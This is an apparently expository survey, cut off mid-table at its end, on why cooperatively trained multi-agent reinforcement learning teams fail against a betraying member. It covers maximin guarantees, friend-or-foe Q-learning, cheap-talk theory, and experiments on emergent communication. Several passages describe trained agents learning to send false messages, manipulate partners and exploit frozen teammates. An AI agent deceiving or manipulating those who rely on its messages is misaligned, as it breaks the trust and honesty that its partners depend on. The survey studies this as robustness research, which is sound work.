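Savcı trained one team on a measure of welfare that gives the most weight to the worst-off agent. Its members learned to always yield, which wasted nothing and gave everyone an equal share. Savcı then froze the team and trained a self-interested agent against it. That agent took the entire resource, six times its fair share, at every level of waste tested. A team member that also claimed the unit would have received (1 − c)/2 instead of nothing, but the frozen policy kept yielding because yielding had always worked among partners.

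In a second team, trained with a different method for fair cooperation, all members instead claimed the resource at every step, so a self-interested agent could get no more than its fair share. But they also did this when everyone was a partner, and at the highest setting their conflicts wasted 90% of the resource. Cooperative training can therefore produce a team that resists exploitation but cooperates very badly.

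A team's performance under ordinary disturbances poorly predicts how it will cope with one bad member. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks involving robot hands, drones, traffic control and power grids. Teams that cooperated better also coped better with mild disturbances, but this relationship weakened as disturbances became more severe.

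They also compared disturbances that affected every agent slightly with disturbances that affected one agent more strongly. In the action tests, they gave a disruptive policy a 10% weight in every agent's choices or a 20% weight in one agent's. Teams that handled the first kind did not reliably handle the second. The statistical tests show that the two abilities were less closely related than abilities of the same kind, but not that they were unrelated.

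Keeping more careful records may not reveal the weakness either. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) considers teams in which a hidden fault can replace a member's planned action with another. The learner records the state, the planned action, the reward and the next state, but not the action the member actually took. The paper constructs two one-step games that produce identical records under the same attack. In at least one of them, the team can earn the best available return every time it plays and still keep making choices that leave it less secure than it could be.

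## Why does a good cooperative policy carry no guarantee against an opponent?

These teams had done well among partners, but many collapsed when a single member changed its behaviour. A high cooperative score sets no lower limit on what the same policy earns when the others turn against it. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy earns at least its equilibrium score against any opponent, because an opponent that deviates cannot raise its own score and so cannot lower the policy's. In a cooperative equilibrium, a partner that deviates alone cannot raise the shared score but may lower it.

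### Floors and ceilings

Write J(π, σ) for the expected return of policy π when the other agents follow the policies σ. The guaranteed value of π is the lowest of these returns:

G(π) = min over σ of J(π, σ)

The maximin value is the highest value that a policy can guarantee against any opponent. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, judges policies by the value they guarantee because many games have no policy that is best against every opponent. This standard favours a policy that can force any opponent to a draw over one that beats some opponents heavily and loses heavily to others.

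Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. "Always rock" has a guaranteed value of −1, because an opponent can always play paper. Suppose instead that the agent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, and wants to earn at least V against each possible reply. It then needs

p − s ≥ V against rock, s − r ≥ V against paper, and r − p ≥ V against scissors.

The three left-hand sides add up to 0, so V cannot be above 0. Playing each move a third of the time gives V = 0.

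John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves has a solution of this kind. If the players may randomise, there is a number v, the value of the game, such that

max over π of min over σ of J(π, σ) = min over σ of max over π of J(π, σ) = v

One side can guarantee itself at least v, and the other can hold it to at most v. A pair of policies (π\*, σ\*) is an equilibrium if neither side can gain by changing only its own policy. In a zero-sum game, the first side gets v in every equilibrium.

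The guarantee follows in one step. The opponent cannot gain by leaving σ\*, and in a zero-sum game the opponent's gain is the agent's loss. So no change by the opponent can push the agent's return lower:

J(π\*, σ) ≥ J(π\*, σ\*) = v for every σ

Now let the two agents share one reward, and let (π\*, σ\*) be their best joint policy. The partner cannot gain by leaving σ\* here either, but its gain would now be the agent's gain as well, so

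J(π\*, σ) ≤ J(π\*, σ\*) for every σ

The cooperative score is a ceiling on what the agent can earn when the other agent changes, and there may be no useful floor at all. Better cooperative training raises the ceiling. (An agent that faces several opponents can still secure a floor by treating them as one player who controls them all.)

Competitive training doesn't automatically give a policy a guaranteed minimum return. Littman tested this in a simple soccer game, in which two players on a 4×5 grid try to carry a ball into a goal. A player who walks into the other loses the ball, so a defender who knows the attacker's next move can block it. He trained two policies with ordinary Q-learning, which estimates each action's return against the training opponents and picks the action with the highest estimate. He trained two others with minimax-Q, which looks for the policy with the highest worst-case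 return in every state. After a million steps, he froze all four and trained a new challenger against each. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each policy won.

| Training | Against random moves | Against a hand-written policy | Against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, against random moves | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, against another minimax-Q learner | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
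| Q-learning, against random moves | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, against another Q-learner | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

The results against random moves are almost identical, so they don't show how the policies would do against a challenger. The last policy had also trained in competition from the start and had the best record against the hand-written policy, yet it never scored against an opponent trained specifically to beat it. A policy can therefore score zero without having been trained to cooperate. Littman explains that Q-learning settles on one fixed move in each situation, and every fixed attack in this game has a perfect defence.

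The minimax-Q policies should in theory have broken even, since the game is fair. Littman attributes the shortfall to incomplete training and considers the better of the two only barely beatable. That seems too favorable, since the policy lost 62.5% of its completed games, but it did far better than the Q-learning policies.

### A joint plan or a safe job

A small game without any messages shows how the best cooperative choice can have the worst guarantee. An agent can commit to a joint plan or work alone, and it has to decide before it knows what the other agent will do. Its reward is:

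| | The other joins | The other stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Joint plan | 10 | 0 |
| Work alone | 6 | 6 |

If the agents share this reward, they do best by carrying out the joint plan together, which earns 10. But an agent that chooses the joint plan is guaranteed only 0, while one that works alone is guaranteed 6. Randomising does not help, because an agent that chooses the joint plan with probability p is guaranteed only 6 − 6p. If the other agent is an opponent with the negative of this reward, the value of the game is 6, and an agent that still follows its cooperative policy earns 0.

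Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, turned the two attitudes into two versions of one algorithm. It stores an estimate Q(s, a, o) for every state s, own action a and action o of the other agent. After each step, the learner moves the estimate for the actions that both agents took towards the reward r plus the value of the next state s′:

Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a, o) + α·(r + γ·V(s′))

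Here α is the learning rate and γ the discount factor. The two versions differ in how they calculate V, the value of a state:

Friend: V(s) = max over a and o of Q(s, a, o)

Foe: V(s) = max over π of min over o of Σₐ π(a)·Q(s, a, o)

The friend version assumes that the other agent will choose whatever is best for the learner, while the foe version, which is the same as minimax-Q, assumes it will choose whatever is worst.

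In the example, both versions learn the same four numbers. Starting from 0 with α = ½, the estimate for a successful joint plan rises to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, and approaches 10. The friend version chooses the joint plan because 10 is the largest number in the table. The foe version compares the worst outcome of each action, 0 for the joint plan and 6 for working alone, and works alone. The two versions differ only in the designer's assumption about the other agent.

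The assumption also affects earlier decisions. Suppose the agent can first choose between entering this game and taking a guaranteed reward of 8, with no discounting. A friend learner values the game at 10 and enters, while a foe learner values it at 6 and takes the 8.

The friend version keeps choosing the joint plan even after it repeatedly fails. If the other agent stays away a thousand times, the learner records a thousand zeros, but only for the case where the other agent stays away. Its estimate of 10 for the case where the other agent joins in doesn't change. That estimate is still the largest in the table, so the learner chooses the joint plan again.

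Bab and Brafman (2008), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games*, point out that learners in common-interest games avoid the harder task of playing against an adversary, and that in general no policy is a best response to everything the others might do. In the example, the best response is to join a partner who joins and to work alone if the partner stays away, so an agent that must commit in advance cannot choose the best response to both.

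The neural networks in the predator and door experiments have no built-in assumption that other agents are friends, but training with partners can have much the same effect. If the other agent joins in a fraction x of the training games, the joint plan earns an average reward of 10x, which beats working alone whenever x is above 0.6. Among trained partners, x is close to 1. If x later fell below 0.6, a network that was still learning could switch to working alone, but a frozen one would keep following the joint plan.

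The joint plan is still reasonable with a reliable partner, because working alone gives up 4 points in every game, a large loss to accept for protection against something that may never happen. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) uses a similar game in which one move earns 3 but drops to 0 if the other player attacks, while another move earns 2 regardless. An attack also leaves the attacker with nothing, so a self-interested player would never choose it. The guaranteed value ignores such motives, so it is the right measure for an opponent who wants to do harm but a pessimistic one for an agent that only looks after itself.

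### When the partner's message can be a lie

The same problem arises when the agents depend on each other only for information. A target is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the receiver has one chance to pick the correct side. It has a cue of its own that is right 84% of the time. A sender who knows where the target is sends the message "left" or "right", and lies with probability q. The receiver's success rate is:

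| Receiver's rule | Sender always honest | Sender always lies | Sender lies with probability q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the message | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1 − q |
| Ignore it and use the cue | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Do the opposite of the message | 0.0 | 1.0 | q |

The receiver benefits from following the message only if 1 − q is above 0.84, meaning the sender lies less than 16% of the time. Combining the message with the cue doesn't help. When the two agree, following either gives the same answer, and when they disagree, the receiver should follow the more reliable one.

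Trusting the message raises the receiver's success rate by 0.16 if the sender is honest and lowers it by 0.84 if the sender always lies. A receiver that follows the message in half the games and its own cue in the other half would score 0.92 with an honest sender and 0.42 with a liar. The better the receiver's own cue, the less it gains from trusting an honest sender and the more it loses if the sender lies.

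These results match the predators' three success rates: 1.0 with partners, 0.84 in silence and 0.0 in the competitive test. The 84% cue was chosen to produce this match, so the match is not evidence that the predators failed for the same reason. The predators also had 20 steps to correct a wrong turn, while the receiver gets a single guess. And the joint plan above drops to zero without any messages, so more than one mechanism could produce a score of 0.0. The example does show that misplaced trust alone can cause complete failure, even when the receiver could have achieved a success rate of 0.84.

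A trusting receiver fails completely only if the sender is also well informed. If the sender guesses at random, the receiver succeeds in 50% of games. If the sender identifies the correct side 84% of the time and always reports the opposite of what it believes, the receiver still succeeds in 16% of games. The partners whose messages are most useful can therefore do the most damage if their interests change.

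Most importantly, the receiver must be frozen, since one that keeps learning from the outcome of each game can learn to invert a consistent lie, as blue could in the door task. How long this takes depends on how many true messages it has already received. If a receiver estimates q by counting true and false messages, and starts with 100 true ones, its estimate passes 0.16 after 20 lies in a row and it stops trusting the sender. After 526 lies, the estimate passes 0.84 and the receiver starts to invert the messages. If it had started with 10,000 true messages, it would need 1,905 lies just to stop trusting the sender. Neural networks don't learn by counting, but they too may take longer to stop trusting messages that have always been true.

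Once the receiver inverts the messages, an opponent does better by telling the truth, and then the receiver should go back to trusting it. The opponent can end this cycle by lying often enough that neither trusting nor inverting the messages beats relying on the cue, which in this game means any q from 0.16 to 0.84. If the cue were much weaker in some games, a somewhat informative message would still help the receiver in those games, so the opponent would have to move q towards 0.5. At 0.5 the message carries no information, an outcome that game theorists also find in analyses of cheap talk. The adversarial messenger that learned alongside blue was close to this point.

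### Situations that cooperation leaves out

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the value of every outcome. A trained network usually doesn't, because it learns from the situations that occur in training, where partners soon stop behaving harmfully.

Random exploration does little to prepare an agent for an opponent. In a common scheme that Bab and Brafman describe, each agent makes a random move with a small probability ε and otherwise plays its part of the best joint action. With ε = 0.1 and five possible moves, the partner makes a particular wrong move with probability 0.02 at any given step, and a particular sequence of five wrong moves with probability 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. The agent sees enough single mistakes to learn from them, but it almost never sees a partner work against it for several steps in a row. Designers also usually reduce ε over time, which makes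 even single mistakes rare by the end of training.

If a situation, such as betrayal by a teammate, has zero probability under the joint policy, the agent's response to it does not affect expected return. A joint policy can therefore maximize expected return and still include an absurd reaction to betrayal. In a neural network, that reaction depends on weights that training adjusted for other situations, so it may or may not be sensible.

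For example, a predator might follow a false report to an empty corner. In training, its partners reported the prey correctly, so once their messages had a stable meaning, it would rarely have found a reported square empty. Faced with the empty corner, it might search the rest of the grid or wait there until time runs out.

Littman saw a mild version of the effect in soccer. After a million steps, a minimax-Q policy trained against another minimax-Q learner was slightly better than one trained against random moves, although in theory the choice of training opponent should eventually make no difference. He suggests that a strong opponent brings the learner into the parts of the game that matter. Li and Dennis likewise start training games from random states so that their agents can learn to recover in situations that normal play doesn't reach.

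Lack of practice explains why an agent may handle a betrayal badly once it has happened, but an agent can be easy to betray even if its experience is complete. The friend learner has learned the payoffs of all four outcomes and still chooses the joint plan. The message conflicted with the cue in 16% of the trusting receiver's training games, and the message was right each time, so the receiver learned to follow the message.

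### How much power does a partner hold?

Li and Dennis put a number on this exposure, which they call power. To find the power of agent j over agent i in a state s, they compare two expected returns for agent i:

power = (return if everyone follows their usual policies) − (return if j takes the action that is worst for i now, and everyone follows their usual policies afterwards)

In a game with one step and two agents, power is exactly the gap between an agent's score with its partner and its guaranteed value. If a message counts as an action, the two examples give:

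| Policy | Return with a partner | Partner's power | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint plan | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Work alone | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Follow the message | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Use the cue | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |

An agent's own policy determines how much power its partner has over it. In the message game, the sender has the same information and the same two messages whatever the receiver's policy, but it has no power over a receiver that ignores its messages.

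Power is measured relative to the other agent's usual behaviour, so low power is reassuring only when the affected agent also gets a good return. If every action of agent j reduces agent i's return by 10 points, j has no power by this definition, because all of its actions are equally bad for i. Similarly, if a receiver trusts a sender who already lies every time, the receiver's success rate is 0 and cannot fall further, so the sender's power is also 0.

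In longer games, the measure covers one harmful step and assumes that the other agent then returns to normal, but an opponent can keep doing harm. Li and Dennis describe workers who can each make a product alone or together form a faster assembly line, which halts if any one of them stops working. If each missed step reduces the line's output by one unit, each worker's power at any moment is only one unit, but the line loses 100 units when a worker stays away for 100 steps.

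The one-step measure can still provide a guarantee if it is low everywhere. Suppose the other agent's power is at most δ in every state of a two-agent game with T steps and no discounting. Each harmful step then lowers the first agent's expected return by at most δ compared with normal play from that point on, so even an opponent that does its worst throughout can lower it by at most T·δ. This requires power to be low even in states that only hostile play reaches, so the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that limits the other agent's power at the start but not after the first harmful step.

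Li and Dennis measured power in a version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soups for a shared reward. One cook can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and each soup needs three of the same ingredient. The cooks share a nearby pot, and each also has a private pot further away. In 105 time steps, they can make nine soups if one uses the shared pot and the other a private one, but only eight if both use their private pots. Using the shared pot is risky because the other cook can drop in the wrong ingredient, which neither cook can remove.

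Trained only on the shared reward, the cooks learned to use the shared pot and earned 104.9 on average. Their power over each other, summed over every step of a game, was about 217 for one cook and 204 for the other. These totals exceed the reward because the same soup can be at risk for many steps.

In a second version, mixing the ingredients caused an explosion that subtracted 100,000 points. A soup was worth 20 points, so ignoring discounting, one explosion in 5,000 games would cancel the advantage of the ninth soup. Yet agents trained on the shared reward alone still earned 104.7, almost exactly as much as before, and their power totals averaged about 140,000 and 242,000. These totals correspond to between one and three steps per game at which a cook could have harmed the other by setting off an explosion. The averages vary widely between the five training runs, largely because either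 cook could end up at the shared pot. The agents had evidently learned to avoid causing explosions, but not to avoid situations in which their partner could cause one, because the danger didn't affect their reward as long as the partner never did.

Li and Dennis then trained agents with a penalty on power, an idea that CPR later extended to communication. They measure power between each pair of agents separately, so the measure can miss what several opponents could do together. Suppose the joint plan gives the agent a reward of 10 if at least one of two partners joins, and both normally do. Neither partner has any power alone, because the other's help is enough, but if both stay away the agent gets nothing.

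## What do agents learn to rely on as interests move from shared to opposed?

A partner's power over an agent depends on what the agent's policy relies on, which depends on the reward it trained under. With a shared reward, agents learn to send informative messages and to act on the ones they receive. As their interests diverge, agents that keep learning usually convey less to each other, and communication can break down well before their interests are fully opposed. Game theorists explained much of this pattern long before anyone trained neural networks to communicate.

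### How much can a biased sender convey?

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who has information that a receiver needs, but who wants the receiver to act on it differently than the receiver would choose to. A department asking its head office for money is in this position if it always wants slightly more than a fully informed head office would approve.

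In the standard example, the sender knows a number m, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It sends a message, which doesn't directly affect either agent's payoff, and the receiver then chooses a number y. The receiver wants y to equal m, while the sender wants it to equal m + b. Each loses the square of the distance between y and the value it wants, so the bias b measures how far their interests differ.

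Precise reports cannot last here. If the receiver believed them, the sender would report m + b. If the receiver then subtracted b from every report, the sender would add 2b, and so on. Coarse reports can last because a sender limited to "low", "middle" and "high" can exaggerate only by moving up a whole category, which may push y further than the sender wants.

The bias limits the number of categories. The receiver responds to each one by choosing its midpoint. Suppose a category of length p ends at x, where the next one, of length q, begins. Their midpoints are x − p/2 and x + q/2. A sender whose number is exactly x must find both equally good, so its ideal has to lie halfway between them:

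x + b = x + (q − p)/4, which gives q = p + 4b

Each category is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length l, the lengths of all N categories add up to

N·l + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since l has to be positive, N categories are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

With b = 1/20, that expression is 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so the sender can convey at most three: 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1. The highest category is the widest because the sender always has a motive to claim a high number. With b = 1/4, two categories already give exactly 1, so the sender is left with one category and conveys nothing, because its message is the same for every m. Both sides would do better if the receiver could learn m, and the sender's average loss would fall from 0.146 to 0.063.

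These limits are only upper bounds. Lecture slides from Columbia University give the general theorem that if N categories are possible, so is every smaller number, including one. Agents may therefore fail to communicate even when their interests would allow it.

A receiver that knows the sender's bias does no worse on average by listening than by ignoring the message, because it can discount what it hears. A frozen receiver can't adjust this way. If it trained with an unbiased partner and learned to choose the number in the message, a sender with bias b that learns to exploit it will report m + b, or 1 when m + b is above 1. The receiver's average squared error is then b² − ⅔b³.

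| Bias b | Most categories possible | Error of a receiver that allows for the bias | Error of a frozen, trusting receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0024 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0093 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0521 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.1667 |

The trusting receiver does better than the wary one until the sender's bias, b, reaches about a third. A sender with a small bias exaggerates only a little, so it still gives a trusting receiver precise information, but it gives a wary one only broad categories. With a larger bias, the trusting receiver would do better to ignore the message, and at b = 1/2 its error is twice what it would be without any information. In this example, then, cooperative training harms an agent only when the conflict of interest is fairly large.

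### Learning to communicate under conflict

Agents would stay at an equilibrium if they reached it, but trial and error may not lead them there. Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, trained neural networks on a similar game. The sender sees its own target, a random point on a circle. The receiver's target is b degrees further around the circle, but the receiver sees neither target. The sender sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 64 to 256, and the receiver picks a point on the circle. Each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target.

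At b = 0° the agents have the same target and the same losses. At b = 180° the targets are on opposite sides of the circle, so the losses always add up to 180° and one agent can reduce its loss only by increasing the other's. For values of b in between, the lowest possible total loss is b, which the agents get whenever the receiver picks a point on the shorter arc between the targets. If the messages convey nothing, the receiver can only guess, and each agent loses 90° on average.

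| Angle b between the targets | Each agent's loss if they meet halfway | One agent's loss if the other gets its way | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0° | Useful communication |
| 60° | 30° | 60° | Useful communication |
| 90° | 45° | 90° | Useful communication |
| 120° | 60° | 120° | Almost no communication |
| 150° | 75° | 150° | Almost no communication |
| 180° | 90° | 180° | No communication |

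Noukhovitch and colleagues searched 100 training configurations for each angle and averaged each configuration's results over five runs. Even the best agents' total loss rose with b, and from 120° onwards they conveyed almost nothing. Yet at 120°, communicating could still have reduced each agent's loss from 90° to 60°.

The agents also generally failed to settle on a fixed policy because the game is played on a circle, where exaggeration can continue forever. On a line, it would stop at the end of the range. In a stable code, each point the receiver chooses would have to lie b degrees ahead of the middle of the category it responds to. But the sender always steers the receiver to the point nearest the sender's own target, so each category extends halfway to the neighbouring points on both sides. If one point is ahead of the middle of its category, another must be behind, so they cannot all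 be ahead by b.

So no informative code is stable for any b above zero, and these agents communicated only while both kept adjusting. Noukhovitch and colleagues regard their results as a match for Sobel and Crawford's theory. The broad pattern does match, in that more conflict means less information, but the theory's stable categories don't exist on the circle.

If one agent stops learning, the other can learn to exploit it. Noukhovitch and colleagues point out that a receiver could reduce its loss to zero against a sender with a fixed code. Likewise, a sender could learn to steer a frozen receiver trained at b = 0° to the sender's own target, so the receiver's loss would be about the new value of b. Below 90°, the receiver would still do better than by guessing. At 180°, it would pick almost the worst possible point every time, just as the receiver in the left-or-right game always chose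 the wrong side when the sender always lied. These losses are calculated, not measured, because Noukhovitch and colleagues only tested agents with the partners they had trained with.

### Who benefits from the information?

Total loss can be low even when one agent does much worse than the other. When Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated the experiment with numbers as messages instead of symbols, the total losses fell. With b at 120° and 150°, the receiver usually came close to its own target while the sender lost close to b, more than the 90° it would have lost by conveying nothing. The receiver was exploiting information that the sender would have done better to hide, though many researchers would have taken the lower total losses as a sign of better communication.

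Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore count an exchange of information as communication only if both sides benefit, and as manipulation if one side gains at the other's expense. They take this distinction from research on animal signals. Either the sender or the receiver can be the victim of manipulation. In this experiment it was the sender, whereas Piazza and colleagues define misaligned communication as harming the receiver.

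To favour fair outcomes, Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest selecting training configurations by the sum of the squared losses. At 120°, an even split and complete exploitation both have a total loss of 120, but their sums of squares are 7,200 and 14,400. However, two agents that convey nothing score 16,200, so the measure still ranks complete exploitation above silence at this angle. Noukhovitch and colleagues also recommend checking directly whether each agent does better than it would without messages, which is safer.

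The manipulation depended on a small technical choice. The sender drew each message from a bell curve, and its network learned the curve's mean and variance. When Noukhovitch and colleagues had the network learn the logarithm of the variance instead, most of the manipulation disappeared, and even at 120° the agents shared the losses fairly evenly. The rewards were the same in all three versions, but the agents learned to communicate in the log-variance version, to exploit in the variance version and to convey almost nothing in the symbol version. The agents' interests therefore did not make the symbol version's failure at 120° inevitable.

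### When one side gains nothing by communicating

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two agents divide a pool of items. The pool holds up to five items of each of three types, and each agent has its own private values for them. The agents take turns proposing a split, and if they don't agree within a limited number of turns, both get nothing.

The agents could communicate through proposals and arbitrary symbols. A proposal had a fixed meaning because it determined who got what if the other agent accepted it, while the symbols were cheap talk. Self-interested agents negotiated fairly when they could see each other's proposals, but only agents with a shared reward could use the cheap talk effectively. Cao and colleagues took this to suggest that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep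 Learning Era* (2020) describes similar failures of cheap talk among self-interested agents in longer social dilemmas.

Noukhovitch and colleagues offer another explanation, that one of the agents had no reason to communicate. They reran Cao and colleagues' experiment and also found that one agent took most of the items when neither could see the other's proposals, but it was the agent that moved first, not second as in the original. Cheap talk had led to a fairly even, if unstable, split in the original experiment, but it changed almost nothing in the new one. Noukhovitch and colleagues spent several weeks on the discrepancy, with help from Cao and colleagues, but couldn't resolve it.

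A much easier version of the task tested whether the agents were unable or unwilling to communicate. For each type of item, an agent only had to choose whether to reveal that part of its proposal. The agent that moved second revealed its proposals to some extent, but the agent that moved first hid everything. The first mover took most of the items when proposals were hidden and got less when they were visible, so hiding them was in its interest.

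Noukhovitch and colleagues then changed the game so that neither agent did well without communication. Instead of simply accepting an offer, an agent now had to make the same proposal the other had just made. Under this rule, cheap talk increased both agents' average rewards, although total rewards remained low and learning was somewhat erratic.

This is good evidence that self-interested agents can learn to use cheap talk when both stand to gain. It is weaker evidence about why cheap talk failed in the original experiment, because the rerun did not reproduce the behaviour. But the agent that hid its proposals shows that a lack of communication need not mean a failure to learn.

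### Predators that stop communicating

The gate in IC3Net directly measures when agents choose to send messages. Piazza and colleagues fixed it open in the experiment that ended at 0.0, but Singh and colleagues let each agent learn when to open it. On the 5×5 grid, the predators' gates were open almost all the time under the cooperative reward and rarely under the competitive one. In the mixed setting, where a predator neither gains nor loses if another reaches the prey, they were open some of the time.

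The competitive predators mainly sent messages before they reached the prey and stopped afterwards. This makes sense because a predator can benefit from sharing the search, but once it has arrived, it would have to split its reward with any newcomer. Singh and colleagues found similar results in StarCraft on a 50×50 map.

The prey, which earned a reward until a predator found it, learned to stay silent in every setting. When the predators were cooperating, it sent messages at first and took longer to stop. Singh and colleagues attribute the delay to the prey and predators sharing a network, which had to learn to keep the gate open for the predators and closed for the prey.

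The prey learned to be silent, while Blumenkamp and Prorok's newcomer learned to send false messages. One likely reason is that the predators kept learning and could have learned to ignore a misleading prey, whereas the newcomer's teammates were frozen and kept treating its messages as true. The newcomer also had its own network, unlike the prey.

Noukhovitch and colleagues object that Singh and colleagues' experiment does not clearly test communication between competitors. The opponents share one network. The mixed setting contains no conflict between the predators, and the competitive one combines a cooperative search with a later contest over the prey, during which the agents mostly stay silent. Noukhovitch and colleagues go too far in calling this later stage fully competitive, since a newcomer to the prey gains more than the predators already there lose. But their main objection is sound,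 because the degree of conflict changes during each game, so the average gate value can't show how much agents would communicate under any steady level of conflict.

### Messages that nobody uses

An open gate shows that an agent is sending messages, but the other agents may not be using them. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, in which messages are related to what the sender observes or does, from positive listening, in which messages change what the receiver does.

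Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on one-step games in which both see a table of rewards, exchange messages and then choose an action. The rewards were random, so the agents' interests partly agreed and partly conflicted. The messages were related to the sender's next action, as if the agents were announcing their plans. But when the researchers swapped one message for another and kept everything else the same, the receiver's choice hardly changed in 89.3% of games with two actions per agent and 99.9% of games with eight.

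An agent's messages remained related to its actions even when Lowe and colleagues trained the agents with every message replaced by a random one before it arrived. The relationship therefore couldn't have developed by helping the agents. It was a side effect of using the same network layers to choose messages and actions, and it almost disappeared when the researchers used separate networks.

The receivers ignored information about the other agent's plans because the reward table, which both agents could see, already contained most of what they needed to know. Lowe and colleagues trained another network to predict an agent's action and found that its predictions were about as accurate without the message as with it.

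The same study warns against measuring reliance by switching off a channel after training, as Piazza and colleagues did with the predators, because the unfamiliar input alone can make a network fail. Changing one message at a time, as Lowe and colleagues did, gives a cleaner measure.

### When an opponent can overhear

Conflict can also make messages harm agents whose interests agree, if an opponent can listen. Vanneste, Van Wijnsberghe and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Communication Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two predators to chase two prey. Each predator had to get close to one particular prey, but only its teammate knew which one. The prey didn't know which predator was after them unless they could overhear the predators' messages.

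The table shows the predators' average reward over five training runs, where values closer to zero are better. The peak is the highest reward reached at any point in a run.

| What the predators had | Average during training | Average peak |
|---|---|---|
| Direct view of their own targets | −50.93 ± 27.65 | −18.6 ± 1.02 |
| Private messages | −64.49 ± 42.05 | −17.6 ± 0.49 |
| Messages that the prey could overhear | −129.20 ± 75.69 | −24.0 ± 1.26 |
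| No messages | −119.81 ± 69.81 | −43.6 ± 1.96 |

The predators did almost as well with private messages as with a direct view of the target. The results for overheard messages are harder to interpret. On average, the predators did slightly worse with them than with no messages, though the difference is small compared with the spread. At their peak, the predators did much better with overheard messages than with none, and kept about three quarters of the advantage that private messages gave.

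The average includes the early part of training, when the predators were still learning what to send. The peak is each run's best moment, which may have come when the prey were playing badly. Neither number measures how well fully trained predators would do against fully trained prey. The private channel was clearly better than the public one on both, but it is uncertain whether a public channel is better than none.

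Vanneste and colleagues found that the predators still sent messages identifying the right target with both kinds of channel, even when the prey could listen. Silence would have kept the prey from learning who was chasing them, but it would also have kept each predator from learning its own target. A message can be worth sending even when an opponent is listening if the teammate has no other source for the information.

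### Reliance without messages

Agents can also depend on each other's actions without sending any messages. The two Pong players in Tampuu and colleagues' experiment had separate networks and no message channel. Under a shared reward, they sometimes learned to rally endlessly along a horizontal line, where each player only had to hold its position as long as the other kept returning the ball along that line. A player that learned only this might not cope with an angled shot, which a player trained to compete would have met all the time. This is an inference from how they played, but it is the same kind of dependence Li and Dennis's cooks had when they used a pot that either of them could have ruined.

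A change of reward can also cause failures that have little to do with trust. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, tested 16 learning algorithms on 20 simulated relationships, such as joint ventures and shared resources, in which agents repeatedly choose how much to contribute. They trained each algorithm under three rewards:

- the agent's own payoff
- its own payoff plus a weighted share of the others' payoffs
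- the average of everyone's payoffs

With two agents, the weight each puts on the other's payoff ranges from 0, for selfish interests, to 1, for shared interests. The two weights can differ. In a game based on the joint venture in which Samsung and Sony made LCD screens, Sony gives Samsung's payoff a weight of 0.86, while Samsung gives Sony's a weight of 0.64, because Sony depended more on the partnership. No agent has a negative weight, so the study doesn't cover opposed interests.

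In a negotiation game, agents trained with the MASAC algorithm on only their own payoffs ended with returns between −14,736 and −6,223 in three of seven runs. When the reward also included a share of the other agents' payoffs, returns were around 24,000. The two rewards measure different things, so the size of the gap means little, but negative returns from a negotiation show that the selfish agents had learned to make themselves worse off.

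In a game based on the open-source Apache HTTP Server project, selfish rewards, which give each agent its own payoff, worked better. Three closely related algorithms broke down numerically and gave no valid result in all 39 of their runs with the weighted reward and all 39 with the average reward. With selfish rewards, they broke down in only 4 of 39. Other algorithms, including MASAC, trained successfully under all three rewards.

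Pant and Yu did not isolate the cause. Including other agents' payoffs in an agent's reward changes its interests, but it also changes the size and variability of the reward, and either could disrupt learning. Attributing every difference between cooperative and selfish training to the agents' incentives can therefore be a mistake.

Retraining under a new reward may not change the policy much, either. Most of the algorithms learned policies that depended substantially on whether the reward included the other agents' payoffs, but Pant and Yu estimate that four were largely insensitive to this. One of the four was MAPPO, which Piazza and colleagues used to train the agents in the door task. Blue still clearly learned different behaviour there under the competitive reward, perhaps because it faced an opponent rather than just receiving a different share of the payoffs.

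Pant and Yu also tested whether an agent could benefit from suddenly stopping its contributions late in a game while the others kept contributing. It did not gain at their expense in any of 504 tests, which shows that these games offer little incentive for a sudden late betrayal. But the other agents followed a fixed schedule of contributions rather than a learned policy, so the tests don't show whether trained agents would cope well with such a betrayal.

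### Messages, partners' actions and the agent's own view

No single experiment measured how much agents rely on messages, on others' expected actions and on their own observations across the whole range from shared to opposed interests. The table combines results from different tasks, so its comparisons are only rough.

| Reward | Messages | Another agent's expected action | Own observations |
|---|---|---|---|
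| Shared | Predators send them almost constantly and succeed less often without them (measured) | Cooks use a pot that a partner could ruin (measured), and Pong players count on predictable returns (inferred) | Agents rely on them less when messages are dependable (inferred) |
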